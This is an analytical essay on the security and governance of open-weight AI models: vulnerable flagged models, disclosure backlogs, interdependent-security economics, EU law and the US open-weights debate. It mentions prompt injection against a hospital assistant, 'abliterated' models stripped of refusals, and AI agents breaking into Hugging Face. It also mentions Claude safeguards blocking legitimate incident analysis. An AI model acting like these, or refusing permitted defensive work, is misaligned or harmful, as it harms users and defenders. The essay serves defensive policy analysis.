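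Estimates of the number of reachable servers also differ widely. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) found far fewer than Cyera did. Of the servers it found, 1,686 were at Amazon's cloud service and 1,004 were at the hosting company Hetzner, so they weren't all hobbyists' home computers.

Some deployers put off an update because the new version would break something else. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell programme adapts each fix to the older version a customer is running. In October 2026, the companies announced that they had found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in common Java libraries. Lightwell's customers receive these fixes directly, but according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026), other users of the same libraries have to wait for a public release. The companies haven't named the libraries or said how serious the flaws are, so those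 users can't tell whether they are at risk or for how long.

### Models that stay in use after a warning

Deployers of ordinary software have tools that warn them when a dependency has a known flaw and can suggest a safer version. Models have no equivalent system, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026). The researchers, from Adelaide University, studied what happened to 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had publicly flagged as unsafe.

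The researchers searched public code on GitHub and found references to 3,757 of the flagged models, or 22%, in 5,040 projects. Other people had fine-tuned 136 of the models to make 419 descendants. They also found flagged models in 1,239 applications on Hugging Face Spaces, where people publish small programs for others to try.

These numbers measure possible exposure, not successful attacks. A flag means that an automatic scanner found something potentially dangerous, such as code that might run when someone loads the file, a suspicious design that could be a backdoor, or an unsafe operation that might run while the model is in use. A flag doesn't prove malicious intent, and scanners can miss real threats or flag harmless files. Similarly, a reference in a project's code doesn't prove that the program ever loads the model. The most frequently referenced model, which appears in 350 of the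 projects, is one that Hugging Face made for automated tests.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked more closely at how programs loaded flagged models. They identified 554 places in the code where a flagged model's weakness could matter, and 553 of them lacked a suitable safeguard. In 261 cases, the programmer had left out or switched off a protection against unsafe files that the software offered. None of the recurring code patterns they found checked a model's hash or origin. These findings make the risk more plausible than a simple mention of a flagged model would, but the researchers didn't run the programs to see whether an attack would work.

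A scanner flagged one model, which classifies text as positive or negative, for a file that could run code when loaded. The model appeared in 449 projects and 82 Spaces applications and had 24 fine-tuned descendants. This kind of flaw is fairly easy to repair, because someone can convert the same weights to SafeTensors, a safer file format, without retraining the model. But only four of the 24 descendants had moved to that format. Converting the original model wouldn't repair the other 20, since each is a separate set of files that its own publisher has to convert. Across the study, scanners had flagged 43 of the 419 descendants. That may understate the problem, as most of this model's descendants hadn't been scanned.

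### Weights that nobody can recall

A flaw in the weights is harder to repair, because converting the file leaves it in place. The developer has to train a corrected model, and deployers then have to download it, test it and repeat any fine-tuning or quantisation. Some will find that the corrected model is worse at their task and keep the old one.

The developer can remove the old model from its own page and ask Hugging Face to delete other copies there, but it can't remove the copies people have downloaded. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a study of publicly reachable Ollama servers, found open-weight models running on home connections, at small hosting companies and in large clouds. Many of the servers at small hosting companies ran steadily for long periods. The developer usually doesn't know who owns such servers and can't send the owners an update they haven't asked for. A licence could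 require users to delete an old version, but someone planning a crime is unlikely to obey it.

Whether a safer version helps depends on whether the flaw leads to compromise or misuse. Suppose a model tends to follow instructions hidden in the documents it reads, so an outsider could get the hospital's assistant to reveal a patient's details. The hospital can protect its patients from this attack by replacing the model, even if no other deployer does. The adoption curve applies here, and each replacement makes one more deployer safer.

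Suppose the developer learns that the model gives practical help with a biological weapon, and trains a new version that doesn't. If there are 100,000 copies of the old model and their owners replace 99.9% of them, 100 copies remain. Someone who wants to misuse the model needs only one, and anyone who still has a copy can publish it again. The new version can still prevent some harm by reaching people who would have misused the old model only because they happened to have it.

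The danger from old weights can decline for other reasons. A model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less dangerous if people repair those flaws before it is widely available. This is one of the main arguments for giving such a model to defenders first.

### More flaws found than fixed

Anthropic tried this in Project Glasswing, which it announced on 7 April 2026. About 40 organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple and Google, got access to Claude Mythos Preview, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). Anthropic also ran its models on open-source projects and sent reports to their maintainers.

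Reporting a flaw can work very well when the recipients have the time and authority to act on the report. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a separate effort in which the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, received a group of reports and completed all eight fixes within hours.

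As far as Anthropic knows, most of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects remain unfixed. The table compares Anthropic's (2026) November figures with its May figures, which Coopersmith (2026) copied to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
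| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number of unpatched ones tripled. Over the 164 days between the two counts, the total grew by about 21 reports a day, while maintainers completed about three fixes a day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if no more arrived. This comparison is rough because Anthropic removed many duplicates from its November totals (*About this dashboard*, 2026), and some of the remaining reports may not need a fix.

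There were also 37,966 candidate flaws, most of which no outside expert had reviewed. Security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those to be real. That percentage includes duplicates and flaws that a maintainer may reasonably decide not to fix, for example because an attacker couldn't normally reach the code. In an earlier update, Anthropic said that finding flaws had become much easier and that the bottleneck was people's capacity to check, report and repair them.

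To speed things up, Anthropic has sent many reports to maintainers without an outside check, so the maintainers have to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed by early November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were confirmed as minor ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The same article reports that Patrick Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's own count is 629, and it isn't clear why the two differ so much. By either count, only a small fraction of the candidates have led to a repair.

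Other finders add to the same maintainers' workload. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds complained that Linux's private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because different researchers were using the same AI tools to find the same flaws. Duplicate reports take up maintainers' time, so extra searchers can delay the repair of flaws that others have already found. They did no such harm in the best-shot example, where each extra searcher added little to the chance of finding a flaw.

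Even after a fix is complete, deployers take time to adopt it. Anthropic notes that its count of patched flaws doesn't show whether deployers have installed the patches.

### How soon attackers follow

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. They can compare the old code with the new, work out an attack and use it on deployers who haven't updated. If AI speeds up the attackers' work, finding more flaws could leave deployers who are slow to update worse off.

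Garrity (2026) looked for signs of this in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* and counted 495 flaws for which evidence of real attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to the first known attack was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. On the invented adoption curve, about 16% of deployers are still exposed after 80 days and about 12% after 120, so the change matters but isn't dramatic.

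For many flaws, a quick update would have come too late. In 23% of Garrity's cases, attacks had begun by the day the flaw was published. This share was lower than the 29% in 2025 and about the same as the 24% for 2024 in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). The number of flaws attacked within a month of publication stayed at roughly 200, even though many more flaws were published.

Figures from Rapid7 (2026), another security company, are more worrying. It counted 146 newly published serious flaws with confirmed attacks in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. The two companies track different sets of flaws, and Rapid7's figures predate Project Glasswing. Attackers seem to be getting faster by some measures, but there is no clear evidence yet that AI-assisted discovery by defenders is the cause.

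Garrity also tracked 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the rate for all flaws published in that period. Evidence of an attack often takes months to appear, so the figure may rise. Of the 495 attacked flaws, 28 were in AI products.

Finding and publishing a flaw makes deployers safer if fewer of them are attacked than would have been otherwise. Suppose attackers have a 20% chance of discovering a certain flaw by themselves, and would then attack every deployer before any fix existed. On average, 20% of deployers would be victims. Now suppose a defender finds the flaw first and publishes a fix, and attackers need ten days to prepare an attack. On the invented adoption curve, 74% of deployers would still be exposed. Publishing would do more harm than good if the chance of such an attack were above 27%, because 27% of 74% is 20%.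 If attackers needed 80 days, only 16% of deployers would be exposed, and publishing would be better even if an attack were certain. The low rate of attacks in Garrity's data therefore favours publishing, although the rate is probably higher for serious flaws in popular software.

Keeping a flaw secret isn't safe for long if others can find it. VulnCheck identified 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Criminals with similar tools could have found them too. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests, open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed-weight ones at hacking. If that lag also applies to Claude Mythos Preview, attackers could have been running their own comparable model by November, when maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

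## Who has reason, or a duty, to protect what is shared?

An organisation deciding whether to pay for protection usually compares the price with its own expected losses. It may ignore the losses a failure would cause others, or decide not to pay because it expects others to fail anyway. A contract or law can then impose a duty, but this helps only if whoever has the duty can prevent the harm.

### When protection pays only if others buy it too

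Airlines often load bags checked in with other airlines, so an airline that scans every bag it checks in can still lose a plane to a bomb. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a bag that began its journey in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes at Frankfurt and Heathrow. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, used this problem to work out when one organisation's precautions depend on another's, and applied the result to computer networks.

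In their model, an unprotected firm has a probability p of a breach of its own, which would cost it L. Protection costs c and removes that risk, but it doesn't reduce the probability q that a breach spreads from an unprotected partner. The loss can happen only once, like the loss of a plane or a secret.

If the partner is protected, protection is worth buying for the firm when c is less than pL. If the partner is unprotected, c has to be less than p(1 − q)L. The limit is lower because the loss may still come from the partner, with probability q, and the firm's money is then wasted.

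As an invented example, suppose two hosts hold copies of a developer's secret weights, and a leak would cost each of them 1,000. Each has a 20% chance of a leak if unprotected. A leak at either host harms both, so p and q are both 0.2, and the two limits are 200 and 160. If protection costs 180, host A's expected costs are:

| | Host B protects its copy | Host B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Host A protects its copy | 180 | 380 |
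| Host A doesn't | 200 | 360 |

Each host does best by doing what the other does, so either both protect their copies, at a cost of 180 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 360. If neither copy is protected at the start, neither host has a reason to protect its own alone. A believable promise from one host to protect its copy would be enough to get both to do so.

A promise isn't enough if protection costs 250. The hosts would still be better off if both were protected than if neither were, since 250 is less than 360. But a host whose partner is protected could save 50 by dropping its own protection, so each would have a reason to break the agreement. When protection costs between 200 and 360, the hosts therefore need something that makes breaking the agreement expensive.

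The problem gets worse in a larger group if one breach harms everybody. If a group has n members and none of the others is protected, protection is worth at most pL(1 − q)^(n−1) to each member. In the example, this value falls from 160 for two hosts to 82 for five, 27 for ten and almost nothing for 50. For airlines the value barely changes, because a bomb can destroy only one plane, and adding airlines makes any particular one less likely to receive it.

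### Tipping a group into protection

Members of a real group have different costs and risks. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) showed that in such a group, one member's decision to protect itself can sometimes "tip" all the others into doing the same. Protection can also spread in a cascade, with each member's decision leading the next to follow.

Suppose four hosts face the same risks as before but would pay different prices for protection. If none is protected, each expects to lose 590, but protection is worth only 102 to a host acting alone. That is less than the lowest price, so none of them buys it. Now suppose the developer gives host A a subsidy of 8.

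| Host | Price of protection | Other hosts still unprotected | Value of protection to this host |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 3 | 102, plus the subsidy of 8 |
| B | 120 | 2 | 128 |
| C | 150 | 1 | 160 |
| D | 190 | 0 | 200 |

Host A now buys protection, which makes it worthwhile for B, then C, then D. Once all four are protected, protection is worth 200 to host A as well, so the developer can stop paying the subsidy. But if B's price were 140, only A would buy protection, and it would drop out when the subsidy ended. The developer would then have to get B to buy protection too.

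*Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) proved that the smallest group that can lead the rest to invest in security is also the cheapest to persuade. A developer or regulator with little money may therefore do better to spend it on a few members than to offer everybody a small incentive.

Kunreuther and Heal also considered fines, insurance and liability. In the two-host example with protection priced at 180, a fine of just over 20 would make protection the better choice even for a host whose partner is unprotected. Both hosts would then protect their copies, and neither would pay the fine. One insurer covering both hosts would have a reason to insist that both protect their copies. An insurer covering only host A can't reduce the risk from host B, so it can't offer A as large a discount.

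If a host had to pay for the harm its leak caused the other host, protection would be worth up to 400 to it instead of 200. Holding it liable would require proof of where the leak began. After the Lockerbie bombing, investigators needed months of forensic work to trace the bag. Watermarking copies of the weights would make a leak easier to trace.

An association can also have its members refuse to deal with careless ones. Kunreuther and Heal suggested that the airlines' trade body could have told its members to reject bags from airlines that didn't screen them. A closed-weight developer has more leverage than a trade body because a host can't get the weights without the developer's agreement. The developer can require a certain level of security before handing over a copy, and inspect the host afterwards.

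### Where the model stops working

The model fits secret weights well, and it also fits some supply chains. Trivy's weaknesses endangered LiteLLM, whose weaknesses then endangered its users. Each party gained less from its own precautions because its supplier could still expose it to harm.

It doesn't fit a flaw in a program that many deployers run separately, such as vLLM, because q is close to zero in that case. The hospital should install the patch if the work costs less than pL, whatever the stranger does.

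In the weakest-target game, one member's protection diverts attackers to the others. Kunreuther and Heal's example is a visible burglar alarm, which gives the neighbours more reason to buy alarms too. But when one deployer searches for flaws, the others have less reason to search, because they can free-ride on its work.

Misuse is the most important exception, because its victims are outsiders. Suppose a filter costing 30 would remove a 20% chance of a fraud that costs the victims 1,000 and the host 50 in lost business. The filter is worth 200 to the victims but 10 to the host, so the host won't buy it. Tipping can't help, because the filter would still be worth only 10 to this host even if all its competitors had one. Kunreuther and Heal accept that harm to outsiders can justify regulation, such as building codes, which protect the people affected when a building collapses.

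Both problems can occur together in finance. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) modelled AI agents that share one underlying model and can spread failures to one another. The paper is preliminary, and its authors are two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names. In their analysis, the agents' operators spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows with how far a failure can spread. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove the shared risk, and recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance. Their conclusion about monitoring depends largely on the assumption that reviewers can't stop an irreversible action. Their numbers are illustrative, so they don't estimate how large the shortfall is in practice.

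### What each party can see and change

A duty can fall on any of several parties, each of which can see and control a different part of the problem.

| Party | What it can observe | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, before release | Training data and the results of its own tests, including tests after tampering | The training, and whether, when and how it releases the model |
| Registry | Uploads, accounts, download counts and many links between models | Which files it lists, the warnings it shows and the checks it makes on users |
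| Host | Its own customers, their requests and the model's answers | Its filters, its customers' accounts and the version it runs |
| Deployer using the model in a product | Its own users, data and network | Its updates, its filters and what the model may do |
| Maintainer of a component | The component's code and the flaws people report | The code and the way it publishes releases |

A provider that can see requests can act on misuse that nobody else would notice. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It closed and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

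A registry sees more of what people publish but less of how they use it. CBS News found that Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes models altered to stop them refusing requests. Removing these models would at least make them harder to find for people who couldn't alter one themselves.

A duty to prevent determined misuse of public weights is most effective before release, while the developer still controls every copy. After release, registries and hosts can reduce casual misuse, while deployers and maintainers can do more about compromise. None of them can make up for a developer's failure to test its model.

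### A framework for developers

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* attempts to set out the developer's role. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. It covers only open-weight models whose abilities in dangerous areas are close to the best available, and does not apply to smaller projects.

Developers judge whether a release is too risky by considering four dimensions together:

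- Deployment environment (E) covers where and under what oversight people will run the model.
- Threat source (T) covers who might cause harm with it, from ordinary users with published tricks to teams with a developer's resources.
- Enabling capability (C) is what a well-resourced person could get the model to do after fine-tuning, which may be much more than it does on release.
- Societal resilience (R) is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance through checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

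A model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb, which the developer has to judge without a formula. An open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed-weight one because it can reach every kind of user in every setting.

Because of the fourth dimension, the same model may be above the threshold in one society and below it in another, but a developer can't publish weights only in the more resilient one. A cautious developer would therefore have to consider the least resilient society its model might harm.

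The developer then places the model in one of three zones. It can publish a green model with ordinary precautions. A yellow model gets a staged or restricted release, and the developer suspends the release of a red one. If a published model later turns out to be red, nobody can withdraw it, and the response has to come from hosts, registries and the rest of society. The recommended steps differ by stage:

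| Stage | Main steps |
|---|---|
| Before development | Filter dangerous material from the training data, and estimate how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards |
| During development | Train in safeguards that resist fine-tuning, and provide filters for deployers |
| Before and at release | Simulate tampering, compare the model with existing tools, choose how to release it and publish the test results |
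| After release | Trace altered versions, look for signs of misuse and share warnings |

The developer should also repeat the relevant tests after any important change to the training, the tools the model can use or the form of release. Z.AI's 2026 release of GLM-5.3 shows how the staged approach can work. Security partners first tested the model in controlled conditions, then more people got access through a service, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety tests.

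The framework is voluntary, and one of its two authors sells models that it covers. It sets no numerical limits that an outsider could use to show that a developer chose the wrong zone. Concordia AI and Z.AI accept that it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a published model and uses it to do harm.

### Guidance for deployers

In joint guidance that Help Net Security reported on in October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that organisations running open-weight models may have to supply controls that a closed-weight provider would have handled.

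The guidance sorts the dangers into 30 types in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias. It advises deployers to treat a model without a signature as an open risk, even if it behaves well in tests. After installation, they should watch for new variants of the model, changes to the registry page it came from, and newly reported flaws.

Microsoft and NVIDIA also recommend protections that a deployer can change quickly, such as filters, access limits and human review, because a retrained model may arrive too late to stop a new attack.

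This is sensible advice for preventing compromise, since the deployer knows what its system does and whom a failure would hurt. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, similarly says that a business deploying a system must make sure it is secure, which includes investing in the maintainers of its components. But a small clinic may lack the staff to follow this advice, and a fraudster running a private copy doesn't want to follow it.

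### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turned some of these responsibilities into legal duties. The main duties for a general-purpose model fall on its "provider", normally its developer. A provider that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation the Act otherwise requires. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

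This exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their providers have to test them (including with hostile prompts), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not the weights are public.

The EU's Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that the code is voluntary. Because developers can't easily monitor published models, the code encourages them to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on their models.

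According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest asking whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

That test covers companies that retrain a model on a large scale, but not the changes that matter most for misuse, which need little computation. For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, a processor doing a million billion calculations a second would need more than 100 years to reach one third of that total. Removing a model's refusals can take minutes. A regulator could still argue that the change significantly altered the model's systemic risk, but would first have to find the person responsible.

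Another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, deals with flaws in software and devices that businesses supply in the EU. Under the version adopted in 2024, its reporting duties start on 11 September 2026 and most of its other provisions apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72.

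The later duties address free-riding more directly, because a company that profits from a free library can no longer fix only its own copy and keep quiet about the flaw. A manufacturer must take care when choosing the components it builds into a product, including open-source ones. If it finds a flaw in a component, it must tell the maintainer and share the code for any fix it has written.

The Act has lighter rules for "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source projects intended for commercial use. A steward must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited flaws in projects it helps to develop, but it doesn't face the Act's fines. These rules don't cover volunteers who publish code without a commercial purpose.

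This division seems reasonable, because a fine would more likely make an unpaid maintainer quit than speed up a repair. But the Act doesn't give maintainers more time or money. It also doesn't oblige customers to install the repaired version, because it places its duties on suppliers.

### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, people in the United States began to argue publicly about who should bear these duties. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traced the argument to the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distilling American ones.

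On 24 July, a group of companies led by NVIDIA published an open letter against such restrictions. It had 25 signatories at first, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, and 77 within a few days, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. By 3 August it had more than 270. Google and OpenAI signed even though both sell closed-weight models, leaving Anthropic as the only leading developer to decline, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported.

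Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains the full letter. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". They also argue that public weights let more people find flaws and build safeguards, and that "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" to those of attackers. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

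Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a post the company published on 27 July that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. He also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

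Amodei disagreed with the signatories' claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and give defenders the advantage over attackers. He thought the reverse was no less likely. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence could take years to develop and distribute. He wants governments to require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

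Both sides have commercial interests. Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or software to people who run open-weight models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. The two sides' evidence also concerns different harms. The signatories' case is strongest for security compromise, because more people can look for flaws and a deployer doesn't have to depend on one provider. Amodei's case is strongest for misuse, because public weights can't be recalled.

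One incident supports the signatories' point about defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, safeguards on Claude models blocked some of Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack, apparently misclassifying them as an attack. According to CBS News, Hugging Face used open-weight models for the investigation instead. This is an advantage of open-weight models, although a closed-weight provider could also solve the problem by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version of its model.

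Anthropic's position isn't entirely consistent. Amodei wrote that whether open models pose a greater risk should be determined by testing "rather than be decided in advance". A few months later, Guillaume Princen, the company's head of international, said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", as Cybernews reported. The difference matters for regulation because a test is useful only if an open-weight model can pass it.

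The main practical disagreement is about when a duty should begin. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for a closed-weight service, which its provider can change or switch off, but anyone who wants a copy of an open-weight model may have one before harm is demonstrated. Testing before release avoids this problem but may miss a danger or delay a harmless model. Amodei accepts that the tests would have to be global to be effective, since a rule that bound only American developers wouldn't have applied to Kimi K3.
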